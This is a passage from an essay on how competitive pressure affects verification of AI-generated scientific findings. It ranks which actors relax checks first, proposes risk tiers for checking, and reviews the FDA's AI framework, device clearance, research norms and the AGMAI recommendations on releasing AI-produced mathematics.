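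The tests help explain why the venues became stricter while many of their authors became careless. A conference gains little from publishing a paper a month earlier. Its name appears on every paper, and its volunteers have to read the bad ones.

### Companies and the regulators above them

Start-ups have more to gain from skipping checks than established companies, and often less to lose. If second place is worth nothing to a start-up, the gap between the prizes grows from 80 to 100, and the penalty needed to deter skipping rises from 267 to 333. A start-up with few assets can't pay that much and would go bankrupt instead, which might have happened anyway if it had lost the race.

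Theranos is the best-known example, though it had nothing to do with AI. It began selling blood tests to the public in 2013, after publishing almost no evidence that its machines worked. Former employees, journalists and federal inspectors exposed the problem, and in 2016 the company withdrew two years of results from its own machines. One fraud is weak evidence about start-ups in general, but in 2019 the medical researcher John Ioannidis and two colleagues found that most of the highest-valued health-care start-ups had published little influential research. A company can test its product thoroughly without publishing, but then outsiders can't tell whether it has.

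AI laboratories are richer and have reputations to protect. OpenAI provided formal proofs for its most prominent results of 2026 but released many minor results without them, as the exposure test would predict.

Drug companies gain a great deal by being first, but they can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence. Errors can also be expensive. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims that its painkiller Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. A company is therefore likely to relax its main trials only after the regulator lowers its requirements. Regulators face weaker competition, and officials get the blame if a drug turns out to be dangerous. American officials have still reduced the evidence they require for some drugs, partly for reasons unrelated to competition.

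### Findings that nobody publishes

A firm that uses AI to find a better trading strategy, screen job applicants or design a material may never publish the result, and nor may an army that uses it to choose targets. Editors, moderators and rivals then can't check the work for mistakes. With the chance of exposure close to zero, only H, the user's own loss from being wrong, deters it from relaxing verification. In the two-laboratory race, H would have to exceed 267 to be enough.

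Some private users do bear that loss. Drug companies tested published findings before investing in them because a false one would have been expensive. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after installing new software incorrectly. A firm that can lose so much has a strong reason to check, but Knight was preparing for a trading programme that opened that morning, and nobody had double-checked the installation.

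Actors are more tempted to relax verification when the harm from errors falls on someone else. A job applicant rejected because of a false finding may never learn that the finding existed. Armed forces can have good reasons to keep their methods secret, and people they harm by mistake can rarely inspect the evidence. Iraqi security forces used the ADE 651, a British-made bomb detector that didn't work, at checkpoints for years. They kept using it until 2016, three years after a British court had convicted its seller of fraud. Bribery played a part, so the case isn't evidence that competitive pressure weakens verification, but it shows how long a secretive user can rely on a false claim.

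Soldiers also need equipment that works, and many armed forces test it carefully. The US Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, arguing that some of its work duplicated that of other offices and slowed weapons delivery. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut reduced oversight of testing more than testing itself.

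These cases can't show how often actors relax verification in private. They became known through lawsuits, failures or public orders, and none involved AI-accelerated science. Nobody keeps a list of unpublished findings from which to calculate an error rate, and even an inspector with full access might struggle to measure one. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* gives the example of an American pilot programme that uses AI to screen some Medicare treatments before approval. Doctors who know about the system may change how they write their records, so its apparent accuracy could reflect that change rather than its quality.

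Private users may therefore relax first without anyone noticing until much later. The reasoning is strong, but direct evidence is almost entirely missing.

### A ranking

The ranking below is based on the tests and on what each actor has done so far. The confidence levels apply to each actor's place in the order. Confidence that competition is the cause is lower for every actor.

| Place | Actor | Confidence | Observation that would change the place |
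|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers whose employers count papers | High | Random audits find that they check AI-assisted work as thoroughly as earlier work |
| 2 | Private users, where others bear the harm | Low | Independent inspectors find checks as strict as those for published work (lower), or that checks were dropped before 2023 (higher) |
| 3 | Start-ups | Low | Most investors pay for independent tests before they invest |
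| 4 | AI laboratories, for minor results | Medium | They hold back results until they have formal proofs or outside reviews |
| 5 | Journals and conferences | Medium | Publishers that charge authors lift their new restrictions as submissions grow |
| 6 | Regulators | Low | One drops a check and gives a rival's speed as its only reason |
| 7 | Drug companies | Medium | They cut safety tests that regulators still expect, or sell more treatments through routes that need no approval |

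The actors ranked fifth vary widely. A journal that earns a fee for each article would probably relax verification well before a selective conference, whose organisers are currently adding checks.

Regulators that relax verification do more harm than the actors who relax first. If each of the 147,000 invented references wasted ten minutes of one reader's time, the total would be about 24,500 hours, or 12 years' work for one person. That is a nuisance, and the formulaic health papers are worse, but readers can ignore both. When a regulator accepts weaker evidence, every company it supervises can submit it, and doctors and patients rely on the decision without repeating the check. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, dropping the second trial let through between 12 and 22 more useless ones. If each took 100,000 patients away from a treatment that works, more than a million people would be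 worse off, though others would gain from good drugs that the second trial would have rejected.

Armed forces may be the most dangerous, because a false finding about a target can kill people within minutes and secrecy can keep anyone from correcting it. A government trying to prevent the most harm would therefore watch regulators and armed forces more closely than their rankings suggest, and worry less about careless references.

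## Matching the amount of checking to the risk

An invented reference wastes a reader's time, but a wrong drug dose can kill. If both have to pass equally strict checks, experts spend much of their time on findings that could do little damage, and companies can reasonably complain about the delay. One alternative is to group findings or uses into risk tiers by how much harm an error would do, and to require the same amount of checking for everything in a tier. Requirements that are strict only for the most dangerous errors are less burdensome, so they may be more likely to last under competitive pressure, unless companies can move their work into an easier tier.

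### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if

(chance of error) × (harm) × (share of errors caught) > cost of checking + cost of delay.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new battery material. The proposal has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the laboratory would waste $20,000 on its next experiment. A check that catches 80% of errors costs $10,000. On average it would save 0.3 × $20,000 × 0.8 = $4,800, so the laboratory should go straight to the experiment.

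Now suppose an AI system analyses trial data to set the dose of a drug. The analysis has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong dose would do $50 million of harm. A check that catches 80% of errors would save 0.05 × $50 million × 0.8 = $2 million on average. The check would cost $1.5 million, including $1 million for the delay, so it is worth doing. The battery proposal does not need the check, even though it is six times as likely to be wrong.

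Both answers could change as AI improves. Checking the battery material would be worthwhile if an AI checker could do the same job for less than $4,800. If the chance of a wrong dose fell below 3.75%, checking the dose would no longer be worthwhile.

The rule leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than the check itself. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of good battery materials, and a good one was worth $200,000, false alarms would add 0.7 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $7,000 to its cost. Comparing checks by price alone can also be misleading, so You et al. divide the price by how decisively the check settles the question. By that measure, a $10,000 experiment that is 80% decisive costs $12,500, while a $4,000 simulation that is 20% decisive costs $20,000.

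Tiers help most when experts can't check everything. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive, experts have time to check 100, and 50 of the findings could do serious harm. If the experts choose at random, they will check about five of those 50. With tiers, they can check all 50 and still have time for 50 others.

Concentrating the checks also changes how much rivals gain by skipping their own. In the earlier race with a gatekeeper, refusing a tenth of unchecked findings lowers the gain from skipping checks only slightly, from 40 to 32, while refusing all of them turns it into a loss of 40.

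### Why a firm should not set its own tier

The $1 million cost of delay in the dose example is the cost to society as a whole. Suppose a rival is close behind and the firm would lose sales to it by waiting, which raises the firm's own cost of delay to $1.8 million. The check then costs the firm $2.3 million in total, more than the $2 million the check saves, so the firm skips it.

The harm from a wrong dose hasn't changed, and the extra $0.8 million isn't a cost to society, because the rival gains the sales that the firm loses.

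The example also assumes that the firm pays for all the harm it causes. If courts made it pay for less than 75% of that harm, it would skip the check even without a rival. With the rival, checking would be worthwhile only if each wrong dose cost the firm more than $57.5 million, which is more than the harm.

A firm that chose its own tier would therefore be most tempted to choose too low a tier when competition was closest. The firm has to supply the facts, since it knows the work best, but someone with no stake in the release date should choose the tier.

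### The FDA's framework for AI models

In January 2025 the US drug regulator published a draft scheme of this kind, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would take seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
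2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use alongside it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

Model risk combines two ratings: model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong answer would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

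In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home might have the reaction far from help, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

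In the other example, an AI system uses images to check whether each vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so consequence is again high. But the factory also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which makes influence low and the overall risk medium.

The amount of checking depends on this rating. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little information. For a high-risk model, it may want full details of the design, training data and tests, and it would expect better performance. The company should test the model on data not used to develop it. If a person will work with the model, the company should also test how well they perform together.

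The framework's consequence corresponds to harm in the checking rule, and its influence affects the chance that a model's mistake becomes a wrong decision. The framework doesn't account for the effects of delay, so it can rank models by risk but can't show whether a particular check is worth doing.

The draft doesn't cover drug discovery. Like the battery material, a molecule proposed by an AI system can go to the next experiment without an assessment of the model, because laboratory tests and trials still come between the proposal and any patient.

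The framework doesn't bind companies or the FDA, and the US health department still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026. But regulators have continued in the same direction. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA and the European Union's drug regulator issued ten joint principles in January 2026, including a risk-based approach.

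### The engineering standard behind it

The FDA took the ideas in its first three steps from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. It covers physics-based computer models, such as a simulation of blood flowing through a heart valve or pump. "V&V" stands for verification and validation. Engineers use "verification" in a narrower sense than the one used here, to mean checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation is checking that the results match reality.

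Under V&V 40, engineers define the question and the context of use, and then rate the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong one. They use these ratings to set a goal for each part of the testing, such as how closely the simulation must match an experiment. Whether a simulation is credible enough therefore depends on its use. Engineers might accept a simulation of blood damage for choosing between two early pump designs but demand much more of it before using it to replace a laboratory test.

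*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) says that the V&V 40 standard implicitly assumes engineers can compare a model with planned, well-controlled bench tests. Separate FDA guidance on device models extends the approach to other kinds of model and evidence. The assumption matters for AI because a model that predicts how patients will react to a drug has no equivalent of a test bench. The FDA's AI draft uses V&V 40's method of rating risk, but engineers' experience with pumps and valves doesn't show that the method works for AI.

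### Stricter trials for milder diseases

Drug regulators usually require the same statistical evidence whatever the disease, allowing a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how that percentage should change if regulators weighed the harm to patients from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the method.

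Approving a useless drug exposes each future patient to side effects, whose harm is c₁, while rejecting a drug that works leaves each future patient with a disease of severity c₂. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured severity on a scale from 0 to 1, using US figures for deaths and disability, and estimated c₁ at 0.07 for all drugs. They also counted harm during the trial, because participants may suffer side effects from a useless drug and each extra participant delays a working drug for everyone.

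A trial's score is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by its standard error, a measure of how much luck could affect it. Useless drugs score zero on average, and working drugs score d. If half of all drugs work, the pass mark that does the least harm is

d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d.

When the two errors are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is 0.71, about ten times c₁, and the best trial has a d of about 2.8. The pass mark is therefore about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96, so more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. The table gives results for five of the 25 diseases they examined.

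| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Participants in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Prostate cancer counts as mild here because most men who have it don't die of it in a given year. Isakov and colleagues later gave ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, so the main result held.

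On this analysis, the FDA's move from two pivotal trials to one by default is an improvement even for milder diseases, although a somewhat stricter single trial would be better still. Two trials, at about 0.06%, are stricter than the best figure for any of the 25 diseases. A single trial, at 2.5%, is too lenient for five of them, including diabetes and breast cancer. But for prostate cancer, the single-trial figure is only about twice the best figure, whereas two trials are about 20 times too strict.

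The answers depend heavily on the share of drugs that work. If that share were 60% instead of 50%, the optimal chance of passing a useless drug for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. An AI company confident in its drugs could use this to argue for very weak trials, so regulators would need to estimate the share from past results rather than accept the company's figure.

The model also leaves out some harm from approving useless drugs. Patients and insurers pay for them, and a patient who takes one may miss a better treatment. Counting these losses would raise the pass mark, particularly for expensive drugs.

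Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board including patients, doctors and company executives could estimate the harms, while the FDA alone would decide on approvals, so that no group could manipulate the result. This division would also suit risk tiers for AI-generated findings. People affected by a finding could say how bad an error would be, but they wouldn't decide whether it passed.

The FDA has not adopted disease-specific pass marks as its general rule. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier evidence with new data. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach in the guidance is to match the usual limit on how often ineffective drugs pass. A company could therefore use newer statistics and still face much the same standard.

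### How findings end up in the wrong tier

Some findings start in the wrong tier. Under the FDA draft, a company whose model isn't credible enough can add other evidence, which lowers the model's influence and so its risk. This is reasonable if the other evidence would catch the model's mistakes. But suppose one vial in 1,000 contains the wrong volume and the imaging system misses it. A sample of 20 vials would include none of these vials 98% of the time. Sampling therefore protects patients well against a fault that affects a whole batch but hardly at all against rare mistakes.

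V&V 40 creates a similar opportunity. According to slides on the IMAG wiki, a US government site about biomedical modelling, engineers who can't carry out their testing plan may need to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and the standard the model must meet. This reduces the danger if people then actually use the model for something less important, but not if only the paperwork changes.

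Generative AI makes it harder to specify in advance what a tool will be used for. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA would rate such a device on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a conversation can begin with general information and end with advice to act. The FDA is considering whether a reminder to talk to a doctor changes the risk, and whether to test whole conversations rather than single answers.

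Companies will also compete over where regulators set the boundaries between tiers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating devices in this way but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools, discourage investment or cede American leadership in medical AI to competitors. The Chamber says the framework could err in either direction, but the Chamber's members would save money mainly from lower ratings. A tiered system therefore moves some of the pressure to relax verification to the decision about which tier applies.

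Other findings start in the right tier but are later put to a more dangerous use. Suppose an engineer might later use the unchecked battery material in a product where an error would do $50 million of harm. If nobody checked it again, a chance of about one in 2,300 that this would happen would be enough to justify the $10,000 check at the start. With a 1% chance, the check would save about $125,000 on average.

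Checking a finding when its use changes is usually cheaper than checking every finding at the start. If 1% of materials reach the dangerous product, checking only those costs an average of $100 for each material proposed. The tier of checking should therefore depend on the use, as it does in the FDA's framework. Each finding should also come with a record of the checks it has passed, because otherwise the engineer may assume that someone has already done the checks the new use requires.

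### What happened to the 510(k) route

The United States has regulated medical devices by risk since 1976, when Congress created three classes. High-risk devices were meant to need full approval, based on evidence that they were safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices use a quicker route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already legally on the market, known as predicates.

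The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, reported in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that Congress intended the route as a temporary measure while the FDA sorted existing devices into classes. Instead, it became a major part of the system. The Institute found that assessing equivalence generally doesn't require evidence that a device is safe or effective. It concluded that the route could not become a reliable test of either and that the FDA should develop a replacement, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011), but companies still use the route fifteen years later.

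Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that more than 80% of the devices cleared through the easy route were moderate-risk types, but that some were high-risk types, which the classes were meant to keep out.

Each cleared device also becomes a predicate for later ones, so small differences can accumulate. If every new device shared 95% of its important features with the one before, the tenth new device would share only about 60% with the original. The easy tier could therefore come to cover devices very different from those it began with, without anyone breaking a rule.

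Two studies show that problems can recur along these chains. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 had used a predicate with such a recall. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a recall of this kind.

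*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% were later recalled. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a 9.3-percentage-point higher chance of recall, but only 0.8% of devices cited such predicates. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Companies and regulators could easily avoid these predicates, but that would prevent few recalls.

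A critic quoted by RAPS (2023) objects that a recall doesn't prove the original clearance was wrong, because it can result from unforeseen circumstances or a later change to the device. This objection is fair and applies to both studies, but it doesn't explain why recalls were so much more common among devices with recalled predicates. Similar devices may, however, share risks that no review would have caught.

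Stricter review before sale might not have prevented many of the recalls either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that went through full approval. Most features of the devices and of their main studies didn't predict which devices would be recalled. Because all 193 had full approval, the study can't show how they would have fared under the easier process, but it does show that even fully approved devices need monitoring after sale.

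In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices, nearly all of which had also been cleared through the easy 510(k) route. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

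Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch too early, but did not test this. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The evidence that AI devices need better testing is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition caused the poor testing.

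The strict tier for devices has survived since 1976, but most devices reach the market through the easier one. Most devices may pose only moderate risks, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But it means that a government can leave a strict requirement unchanged in law while fewer and fewer products have to meet it. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data, which would make it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent.

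### A draft set of tiers

How much damage an error does depends partly on whether people notice it and can still undo the effects. Let v be the chance that someone notices in time, and u the share of the harm that they can then prevent. The expected harm from an error falls from H to

H × (1 − vu).

Suppose an error could do $1 million of harm, 90% of which can be prevented if people notice the error in time. If they have a 90% chance of noticing in time, the expected harm is $190,000. If the chance is 10%, it is $910,000. If the error rate is 10% and a check catches 80% of errors, checking reduces expected harm by about $15,000 in the first case and $73,000 in the second. A check that costs $50,000, including the cost of delay, is therefore worthwhile only in the second case, where the error is likely to go unnoticed.

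The table applies this reasoning to AI-generated findings. The checks are proposals, and the examples would need adjusting for each field.

| Tier | Example | Harm if wrong | Can people undo it? | Would they notice? | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A material proposed for the next experiment | Wasted laboratory time | Yes | Yes, within weeks | The laboratory's own, with random audits |
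| 2 | A theorem or data analysis that other researchers build on | Wasted research | Mostly | Only if someone looks | Formal proof, or an independent rerun with open data; otherwise a clear "unchecked" label |
| 3 | A method for screening job applicants | Serious harm to individuals | Partly | Rarely, without a planned comparison | Independent test on new data, then monitoring |
| 4 | A drug dose or a military target | Deaths or very large losses | No | Often too late | Independent replication or a trial, and approval from outside the organisation |

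Under this scheme, OpenAI could have released its unverified October manuscripts in tier 2 with a label on each. Relying on one of the theorems to protect a bank's payments would belong in a higher tier. Proofs that nobody yet understands may need a separate rule.

The table also gives a way to judge an idea in the FDA's discussion paper. Mondaq reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work for a device whose mistakes are found quickly and do little lasting damage. It would work badly for one that wrongly reassures patients with a slow-growing cancer, because doctors might not discover the mistakes until treatment could no longer help.

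Random audits could show whether the easiest tier has started to admit dangerous findings. Auditing one in 20 proposed battery materials, at $10,000 per audit, would cost an average of $500 per proposal. Auditors who checked 50 materials could estimate a 30% error rate to within about 13 percentage points.

Every material would need the check if the error rate rose above 62.5% with harm still at $20,000, or if harm rose above about $42,000 with the error rate still at 30%. A single new use could easily raise the harm that much, so auditors should record how people use the findings as well as how often the findings are wrong.

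## Whether rivals can hold to agreed norms

Sorting findings by risk can settle how much checking each one needs, but someone still has to get rivals to do the checking. Most research has no regulator, so it usually relies on norms, which are rules that people follow because they have agreed to them and expect others to follow them too. Competition broke the crystallographers' norm against racing for a protein that another team had already crystallised, but other norms have lasted for decades among determined rivals.

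### What keeps a norm in place

In an assurance game, a norm mainly needs confidence, because each laboratory would rather check as long as it believes its rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma, breaking the norm always pays in a single race, so only the prospect of later races can hold a laboratory back. Take the earlier example in which two laboratories expect 60 each if both check and 45 each if both skip, while one that skips alone expects 85. Suppose they race repeatedly, and once one notices the other skipping, both skip from then on. Breaking the norm gains 25 a race until the rival notices and loses 15 a race afterwards, so the norm holds only if

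chance of another race ≥ 25 / (25 + 15 × chance that the rival notices).

With ten laboratories, the gain from being the only one to skip verification rises from 25 to 57, because skipping turns a one-in-ten chance of winning into a certainty. The table shows how likely another race must be for the norm to hold.

| Chance that rivals notice a breach | Two laboratories | Ten laboratories |
|---|---|---|
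| 100% | 63% | 79% |
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 10% | 94% | 97% |

A norm is therefore easiest to keep among a few rivals who can see what the others do and expect to meet again.

A shared gatekeeper can achieve more, since refusing half of all unchecked findings was enough to remove the whole gain from skipping checks. But gatekeepers also need a norm of their own, because a journal that is alone in refusing unchecked papers may lose good ones to competing journals.

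### Journals that refused unregistered trials

Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, or change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. Both are easier to spot if the company registers the trial publicly before it starts. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its members would not publish unregistered trials. The rule took effect in July 2005, and researchers had until that September to register trials already under way.

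The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%, according to Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran it. The deadline is the obvious explanation for such a sudden jump. Later growth is harder to attribute to the journals, because US law has required companies to register many trials since 2007.

Compliance with the details was much worse. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008. Only 46% were properly registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome, and 28% were not registered at all. Even in 31% of the properly registered trials, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. In 2015 and 2016, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans. They sent correction letters about 58 of the trials,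 and the journals published only 23.

The registration norm held best where breaches were easiest to see. An editor can check for a registration number in seconds, but comparing a paper with its registered plan takes much longer. Refusing an important trial over a changed outcome measure could also send it to a rival journal.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, four weeks after Russia approved Sputnik V, the chief executives of nine vaccine makers pledged to apply for approval only after a large trial had shown that their Covid-19 vaccines were safe and effective. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the American election on 3 November. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied in the United States on 20 November, and Moderna applied on 30 November. Both applications included results from trials of tens of thousands of people.

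Conditions were very favorable for keeping the pledge. Only nine companies were involved, anyone could see when one applied, and a harmful vaccine from one would have damaged trust in the others. In October the FDA also asked for at least two months of safety data on half the participants, so an early application would probably have failed even without the pledge. The pledge is thus weak evidence that a promise can restrain companies by itself. The pledge may have helped the FDA resist political pressure, since the companies that stood to gain from a quick approval had publicly said they didn't want one.

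### Asilomar and the scientists' funders

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they better understood the dangers. Scientists appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier ones.

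The agreement became enforceable in the United States in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other labs to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria, used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

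Some scientists followed the guidelines on recombinant DNA even when this put them at a disadvantage. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a military laboratory in England because the guidelines required the strictest containment. Genentech, a start-up, used synthetic DNA, which was less strictly regulated, and produced human insulin first. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's permission, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

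Private companies didn't depend on NIH grants, though many chose to follow the guidelines. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as the feared accidents didn't happen. The norm was therefore never tested by decades of strict rules and commercial rivalry together.

An AI laboratory that proves a theorem doesn't need a journal or a grant, so mathematicians have had to rely mostly on persuasion to get laboratories to follow shared norms. The nearest thing to a shared gatekeeper is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires two years of scrutiny before it pays a Millennium Prize, but OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

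### The Leiden Declaration

In autumn 2025 about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. Participants then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, an 11-page document released the following June. Its main recommendations, according to *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026), are that researchers disclose their use of AI, that every paper go through peer review, and that universities get legal resources and public funding to help them compete with companies. Individual researchers should also take responsibility for the correctness of their results, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*.

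Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that thousands of mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration. But the declaration's rule on peer review depends on journals, which AI companies can bypass. OpenAI released its October manuscripts without waiting for peer review. In a post titled *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematics blogger profbachman argues that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians should instead develop new ways to reward people and evaluate machine-made results.

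### An advisory group without power

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent body instead, and invited others to join. The nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) are unpaid and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

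One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, writes in his blog post *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He accepts that nine people can't represent all mathematicians, and that laboratories can ignore the group and will try to use its statements for publicity. Another member, Timothy Gowers, has disclosed that he has free access to OpenAI's models, a modest interest but one that bears on the group's independence.

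AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI laboratories should release results and received more than 600 replies. It issued its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI announced the group. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to reply, so the survey shows substantial support but not a consensus. AGMAI also asked about only one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details.

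AGMAI first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then treats results differently according to whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI says they should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual.

If nobody understands the result yet, the laboratory should release it quickly and do much of the preparation itself. This includes searching for earlier work to cite, writing a readable paper, disclosing how the model found the proof and formalising the proof as far as possible. If formalisation would cause an unacceptable delay, the laboratory can release the paper first, provided it clearly states how much of the proof has been checked by software. It should also fund the work of understanding the result, for example through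 grants and conferences. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, notes that outside non-profit institutions would manage these.

This norm is easier to keep under competition than one that makes laboratories wait, because a company can follow most of it without losing priority. But it lets unchecked results circulate, and relies on labels and later work to keep people from trusting them too soon.

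### OpenAI's October releases against the recommendations

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after AGMAI published the recommendations, and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table also reflects the three results OpenAI announced on 26 October.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models others can't use | Released more results from an unreleased model | No |
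| Release results as soon as possible | Released most quickly, but let physicists hold back the Yang–Mills proof | Mostly |
| Find and cite earlier work | Improved citations, then left some of the job to outside experts | Partly |
| Produce readable papers | Drew mixed reviews and promised to do better | Partly |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own, but kept earlier versions public | Partly |
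| Avoid using results as marketing | Promoted the release as the start of a new era | Doubtful |
| Disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave average computing use and a few summaries of reasoning | Mostly not |
| Formalise proofs or state their status | Formalised about 42% of main results and warned that others might contain errors | Partly |
| Explain how it chose problems and how many it failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000, without listing the failures | Partly |
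| Fund human understanding through outside institutions | Promised to fund workshops and conferences | Too early to tell |

Disclosure was the weakest part. International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not name the model, and Engadget that the company published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results.

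OpenAI published the manuscripts in its own repository on the code-sharing website GitHub. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company was still looking at community-hosted alternatives. On marketing, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "We are entering a new era of discovery now".

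OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, announced that the model had already solved more than 100 open problems. Much of the testing in the first row therefore came before AGMAI asked laboratories to stop, and keeping those results secret would have broken the group's request for prompt release.

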